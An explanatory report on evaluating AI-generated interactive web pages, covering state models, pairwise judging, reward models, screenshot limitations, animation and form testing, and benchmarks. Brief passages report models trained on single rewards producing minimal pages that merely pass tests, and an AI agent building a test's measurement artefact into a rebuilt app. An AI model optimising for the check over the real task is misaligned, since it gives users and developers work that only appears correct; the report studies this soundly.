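# Evaluating interactive and stateful user interfaces beyond a static screenshot

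## Interfaces with state and how their quality is compared

A user interface is the part of a program that a person looks at and operates, such as the pages of an online shop, the board of a browser game, or the settings screen of a phone. Most interfaces are interactive, meaning that what they show depends on what the person has done so far. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write whole interfaces from a short request, and their developers need to tell good results from poor ones. People can do this by trying each result out. Automatic evaluation is faster and cheaper, but much of it relies on the source code or on a screenshot taken just after the page loads.

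### State, action, transition and observation

React's *Adding Interactivity*, a chapter in the documentation of a library for building web pages, defines state for programmers as data that changes over time. Evaluation needs a slightly wider definition, in which the state of an interface is everything that determines how it looks and responds at a given moment, including data not shown on the screen. An action is something a user does to the interface, such as a click or a keystroke. A transition is a change from one state to another, whether a user's action, a timer or newly arrived data causes it. An observation is the information an observer receives about a state. It is usually a screenshot, but it can also be the Document Object Model (DOM), the tree of page elements that a browser builds from the code.

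Take a sign-up form with two steps, where step one asks for a name and step two for an email address:

```
state        s0  -- type "Ada" -->  s1  -- click "Next" -->  s2
             |                      |                        |
screenshot   empty name field       "Ada" in the field       empty email field
```

An interface starts in state s0, and the transition function f takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. In a form, for example, typing "Ada" gives s1 = f(s0, type "Ada"), and clicking "Next" gives s2 = f(s1, click "Next"). Each screenshot is one rendering of one state. A screenshot of s2 looks the same whether the form has kept the name or lost it, and the difference shows only after a further action, clicking "Back".

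This notation comes from research on AI systems that use websites. *VisualWebArena* (2024), a set of test tasks for such systems, models a website as a partially observable Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, and observations that reveal each state only in part. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model to judge web applications. *TimeWarp* (2026) adds an explicit observation function, which maps each state to what the AI system receives. This mapping can omit much of the state. In *WILBUR* (2024), which describes a web-browsing system, a site's true state includes its network requests and the data on its server, but the system receives only the address, the visible page elements and the text it has already extracted.

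These models treat transitions as deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. This is true of a live page only if the state includes the clock and the server's data. Chi and colleagues include waiting among the actions because animations advance and messages arrive while the user does nothing.

Even a form with a single "Submit" button has five states that a designer should draw, according to React's documentation: empty, with the button greyed out; typing, with the button enabled; submitting, with a spinner; success, with a thank-you message in place of the form; and error, with an extra message. A screenshot taken at load time shows only the first.

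### Why people compare interfaces in pairs

Unlike a request to sort a list of numbers, a request for a book review page has many acceptable results, and people disagree about which is better. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) measured this disagreement in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*. They used two language models to generate 400 mobile screens, four for each of 100 descriptions, and had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs. Two participants picked the same winner 62.4% of the time on average, compared with about 50% by chance. Corrected for chance, agreement was roughly 0.25 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is full agreement. Agreement was highest on form screens, at 72%, and fell to between 54% and 57% on login flows, media players and a few other types.

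The disagreement seems to reflect differences in taste rather than carelessness. Thirteen of the participants later reviewed 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly, and they kept 92.7% of their choices, although they could see what they had chosen before. In their written reasons, some preferred light themes and others dark ones, and some wanted a spare layout while others wanted a fuller one.

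Rating each interface out of ten requires everyone to use the same scale. When Peng and colleagues let participants answer "better" or "much better", the share of "better" answers ranged from 6% for one person to 99.5% for another. Asking only which interface is better removes that source of noise.

Automatic judges benefit from comparison too. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as judges of web pages, first having them score each page separately and then showing them both pages together. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 matched the expert verdict on 60.9% of pairs with separate scores and 70.3% with direct comparison. The average gain across all the models was more than 8 percentage points.

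A comparison also yields a single verdict, even though an interface can do well on one quality and poorly on another. Chi and colleagues note that an application may meet its functional requirements and still be unpleasant to use, or may be the more attractive of two and not work. Tsai, Mao and colleagues (2026) report both problems in *WebUIProof*, where they trained small models to write interfaces. Rewarding a model only for passing interaction tests tended to produce pages that worked but were minimal, while rewarding it only for appearance made the pages look better but did not ensure that they behaved correctly.

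How much each quality should count is a matter of convention. *WebDevJudge* gave its annotators written rules, which were to judge pages by using them, to put working functions ahead of looks unless the request was about design, and to choose between two well-made pages by their looks. Arena, which runs public leaderboards of AI models, has users try two applications and vote for the better one. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* page describes these votes as rewarding an appealing application that functions as the user intended, so each voter decides how to weigh appeal against function.

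### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

Training a model to write better interfaces takes many judgments, and human votes are slow to collect. Developers can instead use a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to give any output a single score, higher for outputs that people would tend to prefer. They can use the score to rank outputs or to train the model that generates them. *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025) uses a simple reward model that takes one screenshot and a text description of the intended interface. A neural network turns each into a list of numbers, and the score is computed from how well the two lists match.

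The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If interface A has score rA and interface B has score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the predicted probability that a vote goes to A is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Because the probability depends only on the difference, adding ten to both scores doesn't change it, and a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

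Training uses the same formula to fit the model to human choices. For each pair, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty across all pairs, which tends to raise the chosen site's score relative to the other's. Chi and colleagues trained their main reward models this way on 20,160 pairs. The fullest version received the user's request, each site's source code and a record of each site in use.

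Leaderboards such as Arena use the same formula to give each language model a single score for its output in general, based on its wins and losses. A reward model instead computes a score from the page itself, so it can rate a page that nobody has voted on.

Giving each interface a single score can hide disagreement among voters. When two pages have nearly equal scores, voters may agree that they are about equally good, or half may strongly prefer one page and half the other. The reasons participants gave suggest that most of the 106 evenly split pairs in the study by Peng and colleagues were of the second kind. A reward model trained on pooled votes cannot distinguish the two cases because it predicts something like the average voter's preference.

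### Benchmark items and the agreement rate

Researchers test a judge on pairs of outputs that people have already compared. Each benchmark item contains the request, the two outputs and the human label. *WebDevJudge* has 654 items. The label favours one page in 269 of them and the other in 276, and the remaining 109 are ties. The preference dataset from Chi and colleagues has 6,858 items, each with the request, both websites, the user's vote and a log of how the coding models built the sites.

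The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same winner as the human label. With two outputs and no ties, guessing gives 50%, so a judge with 70% agreement is two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. In most of *RewardBench 2* (2025), a general benchmark for reward models, the model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Language models also tend to favour an output for its position, so Chi and colleagues run their language-model judges on every pair twice, with the sides swapped, and average the two results.

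Ties are common and complicate the calculation. Arena reported that 26% of the votes in its original web development contest were ties, and it counted each as half a win when it worked out win rates by topic. Chi and colleagues drop ties from the dataset. Li and colleagues keep them as a third label but also report results without them. Excluding ties raises GPT-4.1's agreement rate from 70.3% on all 654 pairs to 83.5% on the 545 that have a winner. The model got 455 of those 545 pairs right, but only 5 of the 109 ties. A judge that never answered "tie" could score at most 83.3% on the full set.

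Human agreement also rises when ties are removed. On a sample of 100 pairs, two expert annotators working without a rubric agreed 65.0% of the time with ties included and 91.3% with ties removed. A 70% agreement rate is therefore harder to reach on a set with ties than on a set without them.

A judge can also produce its own ties by giving both outputs the same score, and how those ties are counted can change a ranking. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tests nine reward models for video, one of which, VisionReward, produced ties on 21% of pairs. It ranks second if those pairs are excluded and seventh if they count as wrong.

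Disagreement among people also limits how closely a judge can match human labels. In Li and colleagues' small sample, experts matched the original public vote on 77.4% of decided pairs. If that sample is typical, a judge that always agreed with the experts would still disagree with the public on almost a quarter of such pairs. Agreement between annotators rose above 90% once they had a detailed checklist for each request, but a checklist narrows what the label measures.

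### Judges that use the interface and judges that do not

*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues) defines evaluation as a mapping from evidence to judgments. Automatic judges of interfaces differ most in the evidence they use. A static judge is a model that assesses an interface from its code, a screenshot or both, without operating it. An interactive judge is a model whose evidence includes an interaction trace, an ordered record of what a person or program did in the interface and what appeared. The trace often comes from a GUI agent, an AI model that operates software through its graphical interface by clicking, typing and scrolling. One model can act as both agent and judge, or a cheap agent can collect traces for a separate judge.

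Human voters judge interactively by default. In the dataset from Chi and colleagues, the median time from the end of coding to the vote was 188 seconds. The researchers kept only votes that followed one to ten minutes of use, which excluded people who voted after a glance. Three minutes is enough to fill in a form, submit it, trigger an error and go back a step. The static judges in the same study had the code, or the code and a picture of the landing page. For the sign-up form, that picture shows s0, where the name field is empty. A voter who clicks "Back" and finds the name gone will count that against the page, while a static judge can catch the fault only by working out from the code what the click would do.

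## What a single screenshot leaves out

An appointment-booking page can go wrong in more ways than the sign-up form. Suppose two coding models each build one for a dental clinic, page A and page B. Both open on the same first step, with a date field, a list of times and a "Next" button. The second step asks for a name and phone number and has "Back" and "Confirm" buttons. The two pages match pixel for pixel when they load, so a judge that receives only a screenshot of each has no grounds for preferring either.

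Page A works. Page B accepts past dates, clears the first step when the patient presses "Back", and has a "Confirm" button that does nothing, so nobody can book an appointment with it.

### Hover, focus and pressed styles

CSS, the language that sets the look of web pages, lets a designer give a button different styles for when the pointer is over it (hover), when keyboard input would go to it (focus), and when the user holds the mouse button down on it (pressed). Usually none of these conditions holds just after the page loads, so a screenshot taken then shows the resting style and looks the same whether or not the designer wrote the others. A missing focus style is a fault because people who use a keyboard instead of a mouse rely on that style to see where they are on the page.

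A button's hover, focus and pressed styles each need an extra screenshot, taken after a script moves the pointer over the button, tabs to it, or presses it without releasing. The capture tool can still omit visible details. For example, Playwright, a browser automation tool, hides the blinking text cursor in screenshots by default, and in a plain form that cursor may be the only sign of which field has focus.

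### Animations and transitions

When a style changes, the browser can show the new style at once or draw a series of in-between frames. Such motion is common. *AnimWeb-Bench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of nearly 8 million mobile pages, in which 77% used the CSS animation property and 85% used the transition property.

The designer sets a duration d and an easing function e, which converts the share of time elapsed into the share of the change completed. An element that moves from x0 to x1 is at this position after t seconds:

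x(t) = x0 + (x1 − x0) · e(t/d)

A panel might slide 300 pixels in 0.4 seconds, with e(u) as the fraction of the distance covered after a fraction u of the time. At constant speed, e(u) = u, the panel has moved 150 pixels after 0.2 seconds. If it starts fast and slows down, with e(u) = 1 − (1 − u)², it has moved 225. Screenshots of the finished page are identical because both versions end in the same place. A screenshot taken mid-slide could also come from either version, because the constant-speed panel reaches 225 pixels 0.1 seconds later. Judging duration and easing requires a frame at the start, a frame at the end and several timed frames in between.

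Many sites also keep a section transparent until the user scrolls to it, then fade it in. A single screenshot taken after scrolling can show the section, but capturing the fade takes a series. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026), a report on having AI agents rebuild existing apps, calls motion a blind spot for any model because neither a check of the page's text nor a single reference image represents it.

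### Forms

A form checks what the user enters, using the browser's built-in rules or the page's own script, and then shows an error, enables a button or moves on. An empty date field looks the same whether the page will reject yesterday's date or accept it. Testing the rule takes at least two entries, one that should fail and one that should pass, with a screenshot after each. Without the valid entry, a form that rejects every date would pass the test. The most useful dates to test are those next to the limit, which here are yesterday, today and tomorrow.

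Loading and server-error states are harder to catch. A spinner may be on screen for only a tenth of a second, between the request and the reply. Playwright can intercept a page's requests, and each intercepted request waits until the script continues, answers or cancels it. The script can hold a request to keep the spinner on screen long enough to capture, or cancel it to show what the page does when the server fails.

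### Navigation

A screenshot shows a link's label but not where it leads. On many sites, clicking a link runs a script that replaces the content, changes the address and adds an entry to the browser's history, instead of fetching a new document. The script also has to restore the previous content when the user goes back. Evaluating a link or menu takes screenshots before and after the click, plus the new address for a link. A dialog also has to close, which takes another action and another screenshot.

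Sometimes the result of a click appears outside the visible part of the page, so screenshots taken before and after the click can match even though the link works. *Video2Code* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for recreating web pages from screen recordings, treats a click and the scroll after it as one unit whenever the scroll is needed to see the result.

Testing whether a form keeps its entries when the user goes back takes at least three observations: the completed form, the page after it, and the form again on return. The test setup can affect the result. When a user leaves a page, browsers often pause it and keep it in memory, including its script data, then resume it on return. *Navigations*, a chapter of the documentation for the testing tool Playwright, says that the tool turns this cache off by default and does not support testing with it on. A form that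 keeps its entries only because of this cache can therefore work for real visitors but come back empty in an automated test.

### Application logic

A single screenshot shows at most one result of a rule. If a basket contains two items at £10 each and shows a total of £20, the page may be adding up the prices, or the coding model may have written "£20" into the page. Changing a quantity and taking a second screenshot shows which it is.

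Testing a filter or list usually requires at least a pair of screenshots, one before the interaction and one after. *WebRISE* (2026), a method for testing generated web pages, gives its judge such a pair and asks whether an expected result occurred, such as a panel opening or old content disappearing. The judge may pass an empty list if the filter is visibly active. It assesses only fully visible items, so it misses a wrong item further down the list.

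Testing a game takes a longer sequence of actions because many rules apply only in particular positions. In the number puzzle 2048, equal tiles merge when they collide, so a move in which no equal tiles meet doesn't show whether merging works. Other rules depend on time. Testing a countdown timer means waiting for it to reach zero or moving the browser's clock forward.

### Data that must survive a reload

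A reload clears the data that a page's script keeps in memory. The data survives only if the page has written it to the browser's storage or sent it to a server. Until the reload, a booking held only in memory looks exactly like a saved one, including the confirmation message.

An evaluator can test whether a change was saved by reloading the page and looking again. On page A, a booking that is still there after the reload might be stored only in the patient's browser, where the clinic cannot see it. Signing in as the clinic in a second browser, or checking the server's records, would show whether the booking reached the server.

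### Which evidence exposes page B

The table compares three kinds of evidence for the faults in page B.

| Fault | Screenshot at load | Screenshots before and after one click | Interaction trace of a whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts past dates | No | Yes, around "Next" with a past date in the field | Yes, if the session includes a past date |
| Loses the entry on "Back" | No | Not for certain, since neither image shows the original entry | Yes, if it runs from the entry to the return |
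| Dead "Confirm" button | No | Yes, if the click landed and the page had time to respond | Yes, if it records the click and the wait |

If screenshots taken before and after a click on "Confirm" are identical, the button may be broken, the click may have missed, or the server may be slow. An evaluator can tell which happened from a log of where the click landed and which requests the page sent.

A trace can reveal a fault only if the session triggers it. A tester who picks next Tuesday, fills in a name and presses "Confirm" will find the dead button but miss the other two faults. A static judge with the source code could in principle find all three, by noticing that no code compares the date with today's, that the script rebuilds the first step from scratch, and that no code responds to the "Confirm" click.

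### Errors that the capture adds

Some faults in a screenshot come from the capture rather than the page, and the most common is probably bad timing. A browser fires a load event once the document and the files it depends on have arrived, but many pages then fetch and display more data. Playwright's documentation states, "There is no way to tell that the page is loaded". A screenshot taken at the load event may show an empty list on a page that is complete a second later.

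One workaround is to wait until the network has been quiet for half a second, but Playwright discourages this in tests and recommends checking for the expected content instead. Its reference page for whole-page checks, *PageAssertions*, describes a screenshot comparison that repeats the capture until two images in a row match. Matching images prove only that nothing visible changed between them, so a page stuck on the word "Loading" would also match.

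Testing a page too early can make it look broken even if it works for most people. Some sites first send a static version of the page and then the scripts that make it interactive, a step developers call hydration. Until the scripts are ready, clicking a button has no effect, and the scripts may erase text the user has already typed. An automated tester is fast enough to act during this gap and can report an unresponsive button and lost text. The gap is still a fault, since someone on a slow connection may run into it. Playwright recommends disabling the controls until the scripts are ready.

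Playwright's screenshots cover only the viewport, the part of the page visible in the window, unless the script sets the full-page option. *AesCode* (2026), which trains models to write attractive pages, gives its judge a single image of fixed size and tells it that anything beyond the edge is cut off.

Full-page screenshots can have gaps too. BrowserStack, whose Percy service compares screenshots, notes that Percy does not scroll the page, so images that load only when they come into view may be missing. HelpWithWeb, a web-support site, adds that Playwright enlarges the viewport to the document's full height to capture the whole page, which can make scroll-triggered sections transparent again. The screenshot then shows the first screen correctly with white space below it, which a judge that sees only the screenshot may mistake for missing content.

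Capture tools also stop motion on purpose. By default, Playwright's comparison command skips animations that have an end to their last frame and holds endless ones at their first frame until the capture is over, while its ordinary screenshot command leaves animations running. Cypress, another browser-testing tool, stops CSS animations and the page's timers during a capture by default.

These defaults suit their original purpose of detecting unintended changes between two versions of a page, where a moving element would cause false alarms. But they also remove the information needed to evaluate motion. A 0.2-second fade and an 8-second fade both jump to the end and produce the same image.

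Capture errors do more harm when the capture becomes the target for a new version. Fawcett describes two cases, in different apps, where automatic tests recorded how the app had been measured instead of what it should do, and an AI agent built the measurement artefact into the new version. If a screenshot catches a counter halfway to its final figure, an agent copying the screenshot may build a page that always shows the halfway figure.

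### How far appearance and behaviour come apart

Many generated pages resemble page B. *HTMLCure* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) checked pages that the model Kimi-K2.5 had written for a collection of 97,000 prompts. Only about 15% passed the automatic browser checks. The failures included controls that did nothing, games that stalled, missing content, and layouts that broke on other screen sizes. A screenshot could reveal some of these faults, so the 85% failure rate doesn't measure how many pages have faults a screenshot would miss. Three benchmarks that score appearance and behaviour separately give a better measure.

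In *IWR-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 28 models screen recordings of people using real websites, together with the sites' images, and asked for working copies. The benchmark has 113 tasks from 100 sites, with 1,001 recorded actions in total. A program repeats each task's actions on the model's copy. An action succeeds if the program can carry it out and, where the task states an expected result, Gemini 2.5 Pro confirms that result from screenshots taken before and after the action. The function score is the share of actions that succeed. The appearance score measures how closely the copy resembles the original at the steps that succeeded.

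Xu and colleagues use a similar design in *Video2Code*, with 85 real pages and 76 synthetic ones. Each task is a single action and the change it should cause. On the real pages, if a task can't be carried out from the current state, the verifier reloads the page and tries again, which keeps one failure from affecting later tasks. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of the verdicts on function that they sampled.

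*AnimWeb-Bench* covers only motion that starts by itself as a page loads. Zhang and colleagues recorded 124 real pages at 30 frames per second and had 14 models and three coding agents recreate them. For appearance, they compare the moments when the page is at rest. For motion, they follow each element from frame to frame and compare its position, size, velocity and look with the original. The velocity score at each moment is

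V = max(0, ½ · (cos θ + slower speed / faster speed))

where θ is the angle between the two directions of movement. An element that moves the right way at half the speed scores (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, and one that moves the opposite way at the right speed scores 0. Wrong easing lowers the score even when the start, the end and the duration are right, because the speeds differ along the way.

| Benchmark | Model | Appearance | Function or motion |
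|---|---|---|---|
| *IWR-Bench*, September 2025 | GPT-5 | 64.3 | 24.4 |
| *Video2Code*, real pages, June 2026 | Kimi-K2.6 | 86.1 | 73.1 |
| *Video2Code*, real pages, June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5 | 71.6 |
| *Video2Code*, real pages, June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 87.0 | 60.2 |
| *AnimWeb-Bench*, November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.70 to 0.88 | 0.30 to 0.45 |
| *AnimWeb-Bench*, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.60 to 0.85 | 0.27 to 0.39 |

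The first four rows use a scale of 0 to 100. The *AnimWeb-Bench* rows use a scale of 0 to 1 and give the range across four appearance measures and four motion measures. The size of the gap between the two numbers in a row has no direct meaning, because one measures similarity and the other may be a success rate. In the first two benchmarks, the appearance score also excludes failed steps.

Comparisons within a column are safer, and the most telling one is in *Video2Code*. On the real pages, GPT-5.5 had the highest appearance score of the eight systems but came fifth for function, so judging by appearance alone would have put the wrong system first. Part of the reason may be that GPT-5.5 received one frame per second while the others received video. Those frames could have shown it how a page looks but missed brief events that show how the page responds. When Xu and colleagues stopped their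 model from going back to short clips around each action, its function score fell by 14 points and its appearance score by 5.

They also inspected 220 failures on the real pages. In 64.1% of them, the controls were there but did nothing or did the wrong thing, like the "Confirm" button on page B. Another 24.1% were structural errors such as missing components, and only 5.0% were mainly visual.

*IWR-Bench* shows that difficulty grows with the amount of interaction. On its combined score for function and appearance, GPT-5 got 61.9 for pages that only scroll and 35.4 for filters, tabs and expanding menus. It got 35.1 for workflows such as booking, and 25.3 for calculators, puzzles and games. In one shopping task, Claude Sonnet 4's copy reproduced the opening layout, filtered and sorted the products correctly, and failed only at adding one to the basket.

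The combined score gives function a weight of 0.7 and appearance 0.3. Chen and colleagues had five doctoral students rate the overall quality of 60 copies, then chose the weights that best matched the ratings. The sample is small, but the ratings suggest that people who see both give function more weight than appearance.

*AnimWeb-Bench* reports two checks that the gap between its motion and appearance scores is not just a matter of scale. In the first, pages with elements that travel across the screen got motion scores 9% to 13% lower than pages where elements only changed size, colour or text, while their appearance scores showed no consistent difference. In the second, five annotators compared eight models with a common baseline on 50 pages, and every model beat the baseline less often on motion than on appearance.

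Ties also became more common when people compared motion, rising from 12–20% to 30–40% for four weaker models. People seem to see little difference between two copies when neither moves much like the original.

A screenshot of the finished page would not show some of the motion errors. On one portfolio site, the photos should fade in without moving, but GLM 5.3 Flash made them rise from below. The coding agent Codex made fewer motion errors once it could record its own page and compare the recording with the original. Its motion scores rose by 4% to 7%, while its appearance scores changed by at most 2.5%.

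### When a screenshot is enough

A good screenshot is usually enough to judge layout, typography, colour and spacing. *GUITestScape* (2026), which studies automatic bug-finding in apps, has a model look for defects that can be seen in one screen without clicking anything. These defects include missing images, garbled or cut-off text, placeholder values such as "null", and overlapping or misaligned elements.

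A plain brochure page with text, pictures and a phone number can be judged almost entirely from screenshots, though it needs a full-length capture, a second one at phone width, and a check that any links lead somewhere. When a prompt asks for nothing interactive, Wu and colleagues move the points for interactivity to other requirements, so a static dashboard loses no points for lacking controls. Only 62 of the 400 prompts in their benchmark ask for nothing interactive.

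Screenshots can still show how well an interactive page looks if the scoring separates appearance from whether the page works. In *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one judge rates only the screenshot taken after an action. A clear, stable image can score highly even if the action failed.

When checking whether a page's functions work, a screenshot is more useful for rejecting the page than for approving it. If page B had loaded blank, one screenshot would have been enough to choose page A. How well a judge can predict people's preferences from a screenshot alone is a separate question.

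## Capturing more states with timed screenshots and fixed scripts

An evaluator can go beyond the first screenshot without having a model operate the page. The simplest way is to take a few more screenshots at set times. With more work, the evaluator can use a program to put the page into chosen states before each screenshot, or to run a prewritten test and check the outcome.

### Three screenshots and a checklist

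*ArtifactsBench* (2025), a benchmark from Tencent's Hunyuan team, scores each generated page from three screenshots. Its 1,825 tasks include 441 web applications, 413 games and 314 management systems.

The evaluation program extracts the code from a model's reply, runs it in an isolated browser with a window of 1024 by 768 pixels, and takes the screenshots. The screenshots go to a multimodal judge, a language model that accepts images as well as text, along with the task, the full reply and a checklist for that task. The judge gives up to ten points on each of ten items. Five items cover what a user would notice, such as layout and feedback after a click, and five cover the code, such as how it handles bad input. A language model drafted the checklists, and people revised them. The template includes some standards that can't be checked from three still images, such as feedback within 100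 milliseconds of a click, so the judge must estimate these from the code.

To test the judge, the team had several front-end engineers score the outputs of six models on 280 tasks, then counted how often the judge put two outputs for the same task in the same order as the engineers. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the engineers' order on 79.1% of pairs when it had the reply but no image. Adding one screenshot raised this to 87.1%, and adding several raised it to 90.95%, so most of the gain came from the first image. Agreement was only 74.9% with the screenshots but without the reply, which shows that the code also contributed a good deal.

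These figures are well above GPT-4.1's 70.3% on *WebDevJudge*, but the pairs are different. Six outputs per task make 15 pairs, many of which probably compare a strong model with a weak one. The team also used the median of the engineers' scores, which removes some of the disagreement between individuals.

### Why a ranking is easier to match than a single pair

The team also compared the *ArtifactsBench* ranking of models with the ranking from *WebDev Arena*, LMArena's original web development contest. The two were 94.4% consistent. WebBench, an earlier automated benchmark, reached 69.4%.

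The measure is a normalised footrule, which adds up how many places each model moves between the two lists. The usual normalisation is

consistency = 1 − (sum of places moved) / (largest possible sum)

For twelve models, the largest possible sum is 72. Swapping two separate pairs of neighbours moves four models by one place each, so the score is 1 − 4/72, or 94.4%. A random order would score about 34% on average, so 69.4% is less impressive than it looks.

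A judge can rank models correctly while making many mistakes on single pages, because the mistakes tend to cancel out over many tasks. Suppose model X is better than model Y, and a judge prefers X's page on only 55% of tasks, with independent errors. X will come out ahead more than 95% of the time over 400 tasks, and almost certainly over 1,825. But on any one task, the judge is little better than a coin toss. A reward model has to score individual pages, often several for the same request, so it can't rely on this averaging.

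Averaging also doesn't remove errors that go in the same direction. *ArtifactsBench* ranks OpenAI's o3-mini slightly higher than the voters did. The Hunyuan team attributes this to o3-mini's robust, extensible code, which the judge rewards and voters may give less weight.

### What timed captures miss

What the three screenshots reveal depends on what happens between them, and *ArtifactsBench* describes this differently in different versions. The first version describes captures at fixed intervals while the page runs. A later version describes captures before, during and after a scripted interaction, although its limitations section still mentions fixed intervals. On the booking page, three captures taken a second apart with no input would be identical, and page B would look as good as page A. One scripted click on "Next" would show that the second step exists, but not that the entry is lost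 or that the "Confirm" button doesn't work.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cookie-Bench*, group *ArtifactsBench* with other benchmarks that drive a page along a path fixed in advance. They argue that these benchmarks can check only what a person thought to put in the script or reference. Voters in *WebDev Arena* don't have this limit. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a static check gave a generated Super Mario game a high score because all the mechanics were present, but a recording of the game in use showed that the character couldn't jump far enough to cross a gap.

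The Hunyuan team acknowledge that separate screenshots may not adequately capture long workflows or game physics. In their results, GPT-5 scored 72.2 on tasks that need no interaction and 69.8 on the most interactive ones, and it did better on games than on ordinary web applications. In *IWR-Bench*, where a program operated the pages, GPT-5 scored less than half as much on calculators, puzzles and games as on pages that only scroll. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but these results are what we would expect if many broken games look fine in three screenshots.

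### Forced states and several window sizes

A capture program can produce the states it needs instead of waiting for them to appear. *RefCraft* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build websites from a visual reference, has a separate capture script for each task. The script scrolls, hovers, clicks and types to reach the states relevant to the scoring, and takes a screenshot of each. A fixed set of browser checks tests, among other things, whether the layout adapts to the window, whether abnormal content breaks it, and whether the controls change anything.

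Chrome's developer tools let a program apply a button's hover style directly, without moving the pointer over it. This is convenient for capturing many elements because it works even if something covers the button. But it only changes the styling and doesn't trigger the page's script, so a menu that the script opens on hover would stay closed. For judging behaviour, it's better to move the pointer. It's also better to press the Tab key than to apply the focus style directly, because this tests whether a keyboard user can reach the control.

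Window size is part of the state too, because many pages change layout on a narrow screen. *ArtifactsBench* uses a single window size, so it doesn't test phone layouts. At phone width, the booking page might push "Confirm" off the edge of the screen, or replace its links with a menu button that doesn't exist on a desktop and needs its own test.

The number of combinations grows quickly. A page with ten controls, each with hover, focus and pressed styles, needs 90 screenshots to cover three window widths, not counting any later steps. Most of those images would show how a control looks, not whether it works.

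### A test that acts, waits and checks

A test case is a short sequence of actions with a stated expected result. A program can run one in a browser and report a pass or a fail without using a model. This one checks whether the booking page keeps its date when the patient goes back:

```
test "keeps the date when the patient goes back"
  open    the booking page
  act     enter tomorrow's date in the field "Date"
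  act     choose the first time in the list
  act     click "Next"
  wait    until the field "Name" is visible (at most 5 seconds)
  act     click "Back"
  wait    until the field "Date" is visible (at most 5 seconds)
  assert  the field "Date" contains tomorrow's date
```

Page A passes, and page B fails on the last line. The other two faults need separate test cases because a script normally stops at its first failure. One long test of page B would end before it reached "Confirm".

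The test above includes waits because page response times vary. *A Survey on Web Testing* (2025) notes that a fixed pause that works well can suddenly fail when the browser is slow, so the test waits for the field it needs instead.

Wu and colleagues use tests of this kind in HTMLBench-400, their benchmark of 400 prompts. *WebWorld* (2026), a paper on training and testing models that write web pages, describes the scoring. A page's functionality score is the weighted share of its test cases that it passes. The models see only the prompt, not the test cases. The benchmark has 6,000 test cases, an average of 15 per prompt. These contain 16,120 steps in total, fewer than three each even counting waits and checks, so a typical case tests a quick response from the page rather than a whole booking.

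### Why scripts break on open-ended designs

The booking test works only if the page has a field labelled "Date" and buttons labelled "Next" and "Back", but a request for a booking page doesn't require any of these. One coding model may label the button "Continue" instead of "Next", and another may fit the whole form on a single screen without either button. Both pages would fail the test even if they were good.

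A script can find a button in other ways, but each one depends on some detail of the design.

| How the script finds the button | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| Visible text, such as "Next" | Different wording, or an icon |
| Position in the page's code | A redesign that moves the button or wraps it in another element |
| Coordinates on the screen | Almost any change of layout or window size |
| An agreed identifier in the code | A page that doesn't include the identifier |

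*A Survey on Web Testing* describes the second case as a common maintenance problem, where a test fails after the design changes even though the application still works the same way. Coordinates can be worse because they may fail silently. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (2026) rejects them for repeated testing on those grounds, and because they give no basis for repairing only the broken step.

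A script written by a language model can still go wrong if the model has to guess the names of elements. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) examined 300 reports from an automated testing system at a large company. The model that wrote the tests made up plausible element names and button labels that weren't in the application. Some tests timed out as a result, and a wrong guess could also make a test operate the wrong element without any error.

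This kind of failure can decide which of two pages wins a comparison. If page A uses "Next" and an equally good page uses "Continue", the test will favour page A for its wording.

Looser checks can reduce the problem. HTMLBench avoids element names specific to one programming framework, and many of its steps check only that the screenshot changed after an action. These checks work on more designs, but they also pass pages that change in the wrong way. Random clicking, the cheapest policy Chi and colleagues tested, doesn't need a script for each page, but it provides no expected result to check.

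In *WebCoderBench*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) used short checklists instead of fixed test cases, because many different pages can satisfy a vague request. Of the 1,572 requests they collected from real users, they classed only 764 as clear. The checklist for a Pomodoro timer, which times fixed periods of work, includes starting, pausing and resetting it. A language model compares the checklist with the page's code without running the page. This method accommodates any design but doesn't provide the direct evidence that a test would.

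### Generating the page and its test together

*InterWebCoder* (Xiao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) avoids the naming problem by creating each page and its test from the same recording. The goal was to train a model to rebuild an interactive page from screenshots of someone using it, which requires many examples of pages known to work.

A GUI agent carried out an initial set of 2,058 tasks on 275 real websites and recorded its actions, with a screenshot after each one. The average task took 10.8 steps, and 61% of the actions were clicks.

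The system then turns each recording into a test specification. Each step lists an action, the element's identifier, any text to enter, and the expected changes. In one example, the agent clicks an element called "follow-button-salesforce", after which the button should change from "Follow" to "Following" and a confirmation message should appear.

A coding agent writes a new, self-contained page from the screenshots and the specification, and must give each element its specified identifier. The system then generates a test script from the specification and the relevant parts of the new page's code. Xiao and colleagues chose to write new pages because the code of real sites is full of advertising, tracking and calls to outside services.

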